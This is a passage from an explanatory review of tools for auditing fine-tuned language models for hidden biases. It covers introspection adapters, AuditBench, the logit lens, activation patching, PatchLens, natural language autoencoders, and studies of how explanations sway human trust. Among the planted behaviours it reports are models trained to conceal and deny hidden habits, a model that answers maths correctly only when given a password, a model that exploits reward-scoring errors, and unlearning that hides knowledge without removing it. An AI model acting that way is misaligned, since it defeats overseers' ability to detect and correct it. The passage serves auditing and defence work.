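Each adapter was nearly useless outside the task it had learned. An owner looking for an unknown bias can't choose an adapter to match it, so this failure matters more than the high scores.

The method also couldn't reveal when a habit appears. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic, but the adapters got none of the 100 codes right for any of the five models. The researchers suggest this may be a harder problem, just as working out a password from the program that checks it is harder than seeing what the program does once unlocked. Many biases depend on who is writing, so an adapter that reported only that a chatbot gives curt answers would leave out that it gives them mainly to people who write in a dialect.

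### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (April 2026) tried to make the method work more broadly by using larger models and more varied examples. The paper describes 682 model copies with planted behaviours in eight categories. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B as the base model.

| Category | Copies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
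| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Behaviours with a trigger | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Simple rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a medical expert focused on safety |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Harmful behaviour hidden among quirks | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence |
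| Deliberate underperformance | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only when given a password |

The adapter with the best overall results learned from the first six categories.

After the basic training, the researchers added a stage to discourage invented reports. They had the adapter describe copies they had held back, and a language model scored each description from 1 to 10. They then paired good descriptions with worse ones and trained the adapter to prefer the good ones. Suppose a copy tells users that their ideas are perfect when those ideas need criticism. A report that the copy pretends to be an expert on subjects it doesn't understand would score 2, because it describes a different fault. "I try to be helpful" would score about 3, because it could describe any assistant. This stage made the reports more accurate for both familiar and new kinds of behaviour.

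To test the adapter on unfamiliar models, the researchers used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. A language model acting as an investigator chatted with each model, used one tool and made ten guesses about the behaviour. An investigation counted as successful if at least one guess was right, even if the other nine were wrong. The success rate was 59% with the introspection adapter, a modest gain over the 53% with the next-best tool. The best tool that reads a model's internals reached 44%.

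When the researchers questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once. But an owner wouldn't know which of the many answers was correct.

Larger models gave better reports. With the adapter, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without it, the share stayed below 10% at every size. These percentages are for new behaviours from the categories used in training, which are easier to describe than behaviours from unfamiliar categories. In another test of the 14-billion-weight model, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised the share from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the share rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories, then levelled off.

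The training examples also affect what an adapter reports. Including the harmless roles in training cut the average rate at which models reported certain harmful AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples taught the adapter to expect harmless behaviour.

### Missing and invented reports

The adapter learned from copies of a model that each had one behaviour to report, but a real model may have many unintended habits. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on a model with 52 known behaviours, all of which exploited errors in the scoring system used to train the model. In 100 answers, the model reported 16 of them, compared with two without the adapter. It never reported that its goal was a high score. In the goblin case, a report like this might have listed several of the creatures without mentioning the reward signal that favoured them.

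The adapter also often reports behaviours it learned about when a model doesn't have them, especially on the base model. Asking again doesn't solve this, because the adapter can repeat the same false report.

Questions about a specific behaviour may work better. In a further experiment, the researchers also trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions, and its answers about whether a model had a named behaviour were then right more than 90% of the time. Even with that accuracy, the answers can mislead someone who asks about many biases. Suppose an owner asks about 20 biases, of which the model has one, and each answer has a 90% chance of being right. On average, the owner will get 0.9 correct "yes" answers and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of the "yes" answers will be wrong.

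An introspection adapter works only on models built from the same base model it was trained on, because it consists of additions to that model's layers. It is also less effective at revealing habits the base model already had. The researchers tested two behaviours, including giving unfailingly positive feedback to a certain group of people. Models reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning added them after the adapter was trained, but in only 8% and 10% when they had been in the base model from the start. Many social biases come from pretraining, so a model's owner would be more likely to miss them than biases added by fine-tuning.

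### Changes that nobody planted

In these experiments, researchers trained a model to have a behaviour they had chosen, but a model's owner usually faces an unintended side effect. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, August 2026) studied such side effects using 213 fine-tuned models that other people had made public, built on Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B.

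The researchers gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and harassment. A language model scored every answer from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the most harmful compliance. For each category, the shift was the fine-tuned model's average score minus the base model's. A shift of less than 0.08 in either direction counted as no change. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither.

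They also designed a new kind of introspection adapter. In a model fine-tuned with an adapter, a layer's output is h + Δh, where h comes from the base model's weights and Δh from the fine-tuning. An ordinary introspection adapter works from the layer's input, while the new one receives h and Δh separately, so it can respond directly to what fine-tuning changed. Because it needs the two separately, it doesn't suit a model whose owner changed the original weights.

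The table shows how often each method gave the right direction for fine-tuned models that were not in its training data. "Familiar" and "new" refer to the categories of harmful request.

| Method | Qwen, familiar | Gemma, familiar | Qwen, new | Gemma, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the commonest answer in training | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
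| Simple classifier that reads activations | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Asking the model directly did worse than picking one of the three answers at random, which would be right a third of the time. The new adapter did much better, but for new categories it beat always giving the most common answer by 7.9 percentage points for Qwen and only 0.9 for Gemma. The ordinary adapter did worse than always giving the most common answer. The tests in the last two columns are much like the situation of an owner looking for an unknown side effect, who has a new model and a new kind of change.

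Unlike the classifier, an adapter can also describe a change in words. In every combination of model and test, Yoshida and colleagues' adapters wrote better reports than the fine-tuned models did unaided, according to a language model that compared both with reference reports. But the study measured compliance with harmful requests, and a model could start giving some customers worse advice without becoming more willing to write abuse.

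### Using an adapter without technical training

A non-expert could read an introspection adapter's report without understanding weights or activations. But none of these studies gave the reports to non-experts, so nobody has shown that non-experts would interpret them correctly or recognise fabricated claims.

Few owners could make such an adapter themselves, because it takes access to the base model's weights, hundreds of fine-tuned copies and two stages of training. Applying a finished adapter to another model takes little compute, so a company that sells fine-tuning could train one for each base model it offers and use it on every customer's model. Shenoy and colleagues have published theirs, which a programmer could attach to a model fine-tuned from the same version of Llama. Customers of a service that keeps its weights private would need the provider to attach one.

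Suppose the water company's provider offered this, and the adapter reported that the chatbot refuses more extensions to people who write informally. The employee could ask the provider to run the same adapter on the base model. If it produced the same report, the claim would probably be made up or describe a habit the model had before fine-tuning. Either way, the employee could check the claim with a counterfactual test that changes only the letters' tone.

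## Can a non-expert read a model's internal states?

An introspection adapter gives its report in plain words, but the owner can't see what in the model led to it. Activations are more direct evidence, because the model computes its answer from them. But each activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and most tools for studying them require programming. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without programming training use two standard techniques, the logit lens and activation patching.

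### The logit lens and activation patching

Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", Llama 3.1 70B continues with "Rome". It gets there through many layers, each of which adjusts the activation at every token. After the last layer, the model gives each token t in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the score is:

score(t) = uₜ · h

Here h is the final activation and uₜ is a fixed list of numbers for that token. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The logit lens applies the same calculation to activations from earlier layers, as if the model ended at that layer.

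Lincroft and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At layer 20, the activation at "Tower" is closest to the word "France", and "Paris" comes third. Because the activation at a token can draw only on that token and the ones before it, the model has connected the tower with its location without using the words that ask for a city.

Finding "Paris" in an activation doesn't prove that the model's answer depends on it, because later layers may not use it or may overwrite it, as in Liu's experiment with one-sided examples. The model may also use information that doesn't appear among the lens's top words.

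Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation by changing it:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt, which gives "Paris", and save the activation at "Tower" in layer 20.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt, which gives "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the layer-20 activation at the last token of "Colosseum" with the saved one.

The answer changes to "Paris". Only the copied activation differed between the last two runs, so it must have caused the change. If the answer had stayed the same, that activation would not have been enough to change it. Either result applies only to one layer, one token and one pair of prompts, so researchers normally repeat the test across many of each.

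Patching is like a counterfactual test inside the model. The water company's employee could copy the activation at "Greg" into the run for "Jamal" and see whether the decision changes. But replacing the name in the letter already shows whether the model treats the two names differently. Patching also shows where in the model the difference arises, which is more useful for repairing the model than for finding out whether it is biased.

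### A stereotype about pilots

Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students followed a tutorial on the logit lens, using code and a smaller Llama model, then explored their own questions. Of the ten who completed this exercise, nine found signs of potentially interesting behaviour.

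One student looked for gender stereotypes in job titles using the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But "steward" ranked highly in several earlier layers, which suggests that "stewardess" may have been a candidate for the female counterpart of a pilot, an association that the final answer doesn't show.

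The student was still "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". That caution was justified, since "steward" might have ranked highly just because stewards also work on aircraft. The student could have checked this by reversing the pattern to "woman: man, queen: king, actress: actor, pilot:". If "steward" ranked just as highly there, gender would be an unlikely explanation. Even a clear difference between the two rankings would be evidence only about pilots until the student tried other jobs.

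The students found it harder to design such experiments than to use the lens. One student generated more variations than they could read. Several said they trusted the technique because they had talked to the workshop leaders, which a person working alone couldn't do. Some students wanted to test whether the model used what the lens showed, so the researchers included activation patching in PatchLens.

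### PatchLens in a controlled study

PatchLens displays a grid of words with a row for each token in the prompt and a column for each layer. Clicking a cell lists the ten words closest to that cell's activation. To patch an activation, the user drags its cell from one prompt's grid onto another's. The tool also has guided lessons, with prompts the researchers had already checked for readable results.

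The researchers recruited 61 people online with no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a browser tool that shows how the parts of a small model, GPT-2, fit together. After using their assigned tool, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
| --- | --- | --- |
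| Correct answers out of 13, average | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Own rating of understanding out of 5, average | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Mental demand from 0 to 10, median | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the tool | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |

The knowledge test was inconclusive. PatchLens users got 1.22 fewer answers right than Transformer Explainer users, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. Transformer Explainer may have taught people more, or the two may have been about equal, but PatchLens is unlikely to have been more than slightly better. About a quarter of the gap came from one question that used the word "weights", which the PatchLens lessons avoid. The researchers tested knowledge only after people had used the tools, so they can't say how much anyone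 learned from either one.

PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did, even though they scored lower. Their ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for the other group. The researchers didn't test these differences statistically, but a tool that makes people overconfident could harm a search for bias.

The clearest difference was in how many people wrote their own prompts. The 21 PatchLens users who did so wrote 78 prompts in total. Part of the reason may be that PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example. Many people also adapted prompts from the lessons. One lesson used "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" to show that a model can use only the information in its prompt and weights, and a participant rewrote it to ask about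 a favourite pet. The study had no lesson on stereotypes, but one might similarly encourage people to try groups and jobs they know about.

People who had difficulty with PatchLens mostly blamed the controls, while users of Transformer Explainer more often blamed the material. One participant spent a long time dragging cells and didn't think it had worked. It is hard to tell whether a patch has worked, because an unchanged answer may be a real result or may come from a badly chosen pair of prompts or a mistake in using the tool. PatchLens scored 59.1 out of 100 on the standard usability questionnaire, below the usual benchmark of 68.

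The study measured what participants learned about language models, and none of them were asked to find a bias. Some biases would also be hard to study this way. The logit lens works best when the next token is a single predictable word, so it suits a question about a pilot's female counterpart better than a job reference that is not quite warm enough. PatchLens runs on models hosted by a research computing service, so the owner of a fine-tuned model could examine it only if the service hosted it.

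Newer lenses may give more informative readings. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes the J++ lens, which has a browser demo. In the researchers' preliminary findings, it revealed the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses did. Lincroft and colleagues chose the plain logit lens because it works on any model their tool can load, whereas more advanced lenses have to be fitted to each model.

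### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A lens reads one prompt at a time, so someone still has to think of a prompt that reveals the bias. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this isn't always necessary. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's activations even when it reads text that has nothing to do with the subject. Their method has four steps:

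1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and record the activations at the first five tokens from a layer halfway through each model.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences separately for each of the five positions.
3. Turn each average into words, either with the logit lens or with a technique called Patchscopes, which inserts it into another prompt and records how the model continues.
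4. Add an enlarged version of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. This is called steering, and it exaggerates whatever the average represents.

For position j, the average is:

δⱼ = (1/N) Σ (hⱼ,fine-tuned − hⱼ,base)

Here N is the number of texts, and Σ adds up the differences for all of them. The texts cover many subjects, so changes that depend on a particular subject tend to cancel out. This leaves the change that fine-tuning makes to the activations regardless of subject.

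One of the test models had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, much as the student model in Cloud and colleagues' experiments had learned a preference for owls. Its average difference pointed to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something about a "cozy cat coffee". The method can therefore reveal a bias that someone inspecting the training data would miss.

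The researchers then gave the traces to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. The agent could also send prompts to both versions of each model. Another language model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required details.

| | With the traces, 5 prompts | Without the traces, 50 prompts |
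| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade of 2 or more | 91% of models | 39% of models |
| Grade of 4 or more | 30% of models | 1% of models |

With the traces but no prompts, the agent still earned at least a 2 for 82% of the models, so the traces were much more useful than extra prompts. But the agent could earn a 2 by identifying only the general topic of the training, such as baking for a model that had learned false facts about baking.

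An owner usually knows the topic of their own training data, so the water company would gain little from learning that its chatbot had studied letters about unpaid bills. If the chatbot had learned to refuse customers who write informally, the change might appear only when it read their letters, and averaging over unrelated text would probably hide it. The method works better for a preference that affects everything the model does, such as the love of cats, than for a bias that depends on who is writing.

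Minder and colleagues also doubt that their test models are realistic. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too specifically. If every example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking. To test this, they removed the average difference from three fine-tuned models while the models processed text. All three then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better.

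More varied training data weakened the traces. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced them substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agents' average grades fell to 2 or below. Broad training, such as teaching a model to hold conversations, left little or no trace, and more realistic training on a specialist subject left weaker traces than those in the test models. A company that fine-tunes a model only on its own letters may therefore leave a readable trace, but the 91% success rate is a poor guide to how much someone could learn from it.

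In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare fine-tuned and base models one neuron at a time. A neuron is a single unit of the network that adds a fixed list of numbers to the activation, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds to the text. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and the neurons themselves needed no extra training or labelled examples. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it. An owner who repairs a biased model should therefore be careful about concluding from its answers alone that the bias is gone.

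### Turning activations into sentences

A list such as "France", "Paris" leaves the user to work out what an activation represents. Patchscopes can instead produce a full sentence by having the model answer a question about the activation. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) showed that the model's biases can distort this answer.

In one experiment, researchers had a model read a text that described broccoli as purple, and saved the model's activation at "broccoli". They then asked the model, "The color of x is green or purple?", with the saved activation in place of "x". The activation contained the information that this broccoli was purple, but the model still answered "green", because broccoli is usually green in the text it learned from.

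The researchers repeated this test with many objects and four small models. They compared objects that a model strongly associated with one colour to objects for which it had no clear colour preference. The explanations matched the original text less often for the strongly associated objects, by 18.84% on average and by up to 28.47%.

This is a particular problem for anyone looking for social bias. Suppose a text describes a male nurse, and the explanation of the activation at "nurse" contains "she". The stereotype may have affected how the model read the text, or only how it wrote the explanation. A reader can't tell which, and explanations are least reliable for the strongest stereotypes.

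Gong and colleagues propose a correction that compares two versions of the question. One contains the saved activation, and the other contains the ordinary word "broccoli", so its scores show what the model would answer without the original text. The corrected score for each possible answer is:

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with activation − α × score with ordinary word

α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the ordinary word gives "green" a score of 5 and "purple" a score of 1, while the saved activation gives them 4 and 3. The activation has moved the scores towards "purple", but "green" still scores higher. With α = 1, the correction doubles the activation's scores and subtracts the ordinary word's. This gives 8 − 5 = 3 for "green" and 6 − 1 = 5 for "purple", so the model answers correctly. The correction improved on existing methods by up to 33%. But the broccoli question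 names both colours, so someone using the method this way must already suspect what the activation might contain.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require a specific question. It uses one copy of a model to turn an activation h into a text V(h), and another copy, R, to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training both copies together aims to make the difference between the original and the rebuilt activation as small as possible:

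error = |h − R(V(h))|²

The reasoning is that if another model can rebuild an activation from a text, the text must contain a lot of information about that activation. But the training doesn't directly reward explanations for being faithful or easy to understand, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A text could include a false detail and still allow a good reconstruction.

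The explanations became more informative during training. Some mentioned a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Such an explanation could show a chatbot's owner that the model had guessed a customer's gender, but not whether the guess affected its advice. To find that out, the owner would need to change the activation, as in patching, or run a counterfactual test on the advice.

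Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the explanations, and in less than 3% when it had only other tools. In a real case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible.

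The explanations can also include made-up details. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model had read. A user can catch such mistakes by checking the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to verify. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods. Producing the explanations also takes a lot of compute, because each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe. Non-experts can try the method on several open models through a public browser demo.

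In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could pay off within about 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that translating activations into text is proving practical and that such tools now underlie monitors Anthropic runs in production. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If specialists with full access to a model use these explanations only alongside other checks, a non-expert has even less reason to rely on them alone.

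Such tools are becoming more necessary, though. Lindsey expects people to catch fewer problems by reading models' answers and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

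## Do explanations help people see a bias?

An explanation can be accurate and still make people trust a biased model more. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which they need to practise law. The model's only rule was that every Black man fails and everyone else passes. It was a simple classifier that used a table of candidates' details, not a language model.

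The experiment had 83 lay participants. Each looked at eight candidates, saw the model's prediction for each one, and judged whether the candidate would pass. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see different amounts of information:

- 28 people saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about the prestigious university where the model came from.
- 27 people also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
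- 28 people saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of three similar candidates.

All the information in the explanations was true, but almost none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair. The charts covered every detail in the data, although the model used only race and gender. The examples of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

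The model's rule was unfair and also made its predictions less accurate. The model's accuracy was 93.7%, but 94.8% of candidates passed, so a model that passed everyone would have been more accurate. Out of 1,000 candidates, it would have been right about 948, while this model was right about 937. The two differ only in how they treat Black men, so this model wrongly failed 11 more Black men than it correctly failed.

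People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. When they misjudged a candidate, they had followed the model 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. They averaged 25.3 on a trust questionnaire, compared with 16.8 for people who saw the least. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the least mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the whole rule.

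The sample was small, and the fairness ratings were less clear-cut. The groups differed significantly on whether the model was fair to different races, but not on gender, overall bias or ethics. The researchers also deliberately left out information that would have exposed the rule, such as how much each detail affected the prediction. The experiment is good evidence against padding an explanation with irrelevant facts, but it doesn't test explanations that show what a model relied on.

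### Knowing what to look for

Earlier research on image models did test such explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on images with a planted shortcut. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of the youngest children, so a model could recognise that age group by the tag instead of the bones. They then tried three kinds of explanation:

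- A heatmap marks the parts of an image that most affected the answer.
- A concept test measures how much a concept that the user names, such as "hospital tag", affects the answer.
- A ranking of training images shows which ones most influenced the answer.

Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image. But someone who didn't know about the tag might inspect only images without it, and those heatmaps gave no clear sign of a problem. Heatmaps also tended to give false alarms by highlighting the tag for models that didn't rely on it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, which is less visible than the tag, neither heatmaps nor concept tests reliably exposed it, even when the researchers knew it was there.

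The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess models that identify dog breeds. The team told some participants about possible shortcuts and left the others to find any problem themselves. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Faulty model, people not told | Faulty model, people told | Sound model, people not told | Sound model, people told |
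| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Explanations lowered the faulty model's rating among people who hadn't been told about shortcuts, but only to 3, which is neutral. People rejected the faulty model only when they knew about possible shortcuts and had the concept test, which works only if somebody names the right concept. Without an explanation, people who knew about shortcuts rated the sound model lower than people who didn't, but they still gave the faulty model a 4.

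In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that some explanations contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. For each shortcut, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a separate program to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The score is the share of explanations the program classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

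When the shortcut was a small square in the corner of pictures of simple shapes, the program scored 88.7% with influential training images, 79.9% with heatmaps and 71.5% with concepts. Unlike the earlier measures, this score lets us compare different kinds of explanation directly.

The two studies are compatible, because the program had been trained on labelled examples of the shortcut it had to detect. It therefore had prior information about the shortcut, like the participants who knew about possible shortcuts. Someone with one fine-tuned model and an unknown bias has no such examples, and can't read heatmap patterns that only a trained program can detect.

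### Highlighted words

For text, the equivalent of a heatmap highlights the words that most affected an answer. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 versions of this technique on language models that decide whether online comments are toxic. They first measured bias with a counterfactual test on each comment:

unfairness = |p(original comment) − average p(comment with another group's words)|

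Here p is the probability the model gives its original decision. If a model gives a comment about a Black man a 70% probability of being toxic, and 55% when "white" replaces "Black", the unfairness is 0.15.

A technique called occlusion produces an explanation in a similar way, by hiding one word at a time. If hiding the word "Black" lowers the probability from 70% to 60%, that word's importance is 0.10. An explanation helps find biased decisions if words for social groups have high importance in the comments where swapping those words changes the answer most.

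On decisions about race, the best word-importance technique had a correlation of 0.66 with measured unfairness for BERT, an older model, but only 0.32 for Qwen3-4B, a more recent chatbot model. This technique was still more useful than asking a language model to judge. When asked which of its 4,000 decisions relied on bias or stereotypes, Qwen3-4B picked 86, and these were less biased on average than the rest. A larger model did better, but not as well as the best word-importance techniques.

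Highlighted words were a poor way to choose the fairest of several models, though. A counterfactual test, which swaps the words that name a group in a sample of comments and measures how the model's output changes, predicted fairness more reliably and often took less computing. An owner who already knows which words to swap should therefore use that test instead.

Wang and colleagues also asked six annotators to look at highlighted words in 48 comments and rate how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings matched the measured unfairness best, with a correlation of 0.43, when a version of occlusion chose the highlights. The technique they found easiest to understand (3.18 out of 5) gave a correlation of only 0.12, while the one they found hardest (2.26) gave 0.40. These figures are rough because there were only six annotators, and nobody rated bias without an explanation,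 so we can't tell how much the highlighting helped. Still, the results are a reason to test whether people find biases with a tool, as well as whether they like using it.

### Explanations that people prefer

People strongly prefer explanations written in sentences to highlighted words. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare the two as ways of explaining why an AI system had labelled a product review as fake. One of the written explanations pointed out that the reviewer described the product as both a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. The alternative was the review with some words coloured.

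Participants compared the explanations on a scale from −2 (highlighting was much better) to +2 (sentences were much better). The averages were 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help in making a decision. Sentences were also rated better for satisfaction, persuasiveness and mental effort. Answers about satisfaction, understanding, trust and decisions were almost perfectly correlated, so the six results are not independent. Participants may have had one favourable overall impression of the sentences.

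The study didn't test whether the sentences helped anyone make better decisions, or whether they reflected what the system had relied on. The researchers had first interviewed ten people about what makes a review look fake, then instructed a language model to explain its decisions using those cues. Their final prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". This is a good way to produce reasons that people recognise, but those reasons could hide a bias. For example, a model that is more likely to label reviews in a particular dialect as fake could still give repetitive praise as a plausible reason.

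Written reasoning has the same weakness, as the loan decisions that left out religion showed. *BiasTrace* (2026) also reports that answers can be biased even when the reasoning contains no openly biased language, and that overthinking was an especially strong warning sign. A reader who checks only for offensive or stereotyped remarks would miss that sign.

More detailed explanations can also be more persuasive. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Qile Wang, 2026), 124 people judged the political slant of news articles with help from GPT-4. The odds that someone changed their judgement were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. For example, if 20% of people changed their minds after a brief explanation, about 43% would after a detailed one. Detailed explanations also seemed to make people more confident and agree more with the AI, even when its answer differed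 from the label given to the article's publisher. Political slant is partly a matter of opinion, so these changes weren't necessarily mistakes.

The effect of explanations is easier to test with factual questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions and a language model's answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when there were links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. The experiment tested wrong answers, not biased ones, which may contain no false statement for a source to correct.

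A model's explanations may also differ between groups. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, had five models justify identical decisions about people whose details differed only in a trait such as race, gender or age. The explanations in each pair differed in length by about 30 words on average, and also in tone and certainty. But these averages don't show which group got the longer explanation, and swapping one name for another from the same group might also change the length. The differences are weak evidence of bias, but they are a reason to compare a model's explanations as well as its decisions.

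### What a useful explanation would contain

Someone looking for a bias needs to know how the model treats different groups, what it relied on and how certain the finding is. The table gives a possible example of each kind of information for the water company's chatbot, and shows whether researchers have tested that kind with people.

| Information | Example | Tested with people? |
| --- | --- | --- |
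| How groups compare | The chatbot granted 65 of 100 requests from Greg and 50 of 100 from Jamal | Yes, with a simple loan model |
| What the model relied on | Changing only the name changed the decision | Yes, mostly with simple models or images |
| How sure the tool is | The true gap is probably between 1.5 and 28.5 percentage points | Not for explanations of bias |

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested the effect of telling people what a model relied on and how groups compared. They asked 350 lay people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. In one version, the model used the applicant's gender. In another, it used the applicant's university and penalized applicants who had attended a women's college. Some participants saw a chart of how much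 each detail about the applicant had affected the model's prediction.

The chart helped people recognise the unfairness when it included gender, but not when it included only the university. In both versions, people who saw the chart accepted fewer women than people who didn't see it. Some adopted the model's bias as their own reasoning. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

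After participants had seen ten applicants, the researchers told them that the model had predicted repayment for 40% of women and 60% of men, a ratio of about 0.67. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of discrimination. Some participants also learned which universities were women's colleges.

In the university version, people who received both facts but no chart became more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions didn't become significantly fairer. People who also had the chart recognised the unfairness and accepted more women, though part of this change may have come from practice, because everyone received the new information after the first ten applicants. The decisions of people with the chart were still no fairer than those of people who had received neither the chart nor the new information, so the comparison of groups had mostly undone the harm from the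 chart.

This result is more encouraging for a biased model's owner than for someone who has to follow its advice. An owner who recognises the bias can retrain the model, change its prompt or stop using it instead of correcting each decision by hand. The result also fits the finding that general warnings about the slanted writing assistant, which gave users no such details, did not work.

The design of an explanation also affects how much bias people perceive. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared five ways of visualising a model's decisions for non-experts. When people understood a visualisation better, they perceived more bias and trusted the model less. But changing the design could also make people perceive less bias and trust the model more, so their perceptions are not a reliable measure of how biased a model is.

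A written rule might be clearer than a chart. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that expresses a text classifier's shortcuts as explicit rules and checks that the classifier relies on them. For the clinic's model, such a rule might be that a message containing "out of hours" counts as urgent. A doctor could understand that immediately. But a rule that mentions a particular university would mean little to someone who didn't know it was a women's college, so the tool would also need to show which groups the rule affects.

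Correll and colleagues leave the effect of disclosing uncertainty to future research. Kim and colleagues review studies of ordinary chatbot answers in which some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people decide when to rely on an answer and others didn't. For the water company, a 15-point gap is much weaker evidence of bias after 20 runs for each name than after 100, but an employee couldn't tell the two cases apart if the tool reported only "15 points".

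## How can we tell whether a detection tool works?

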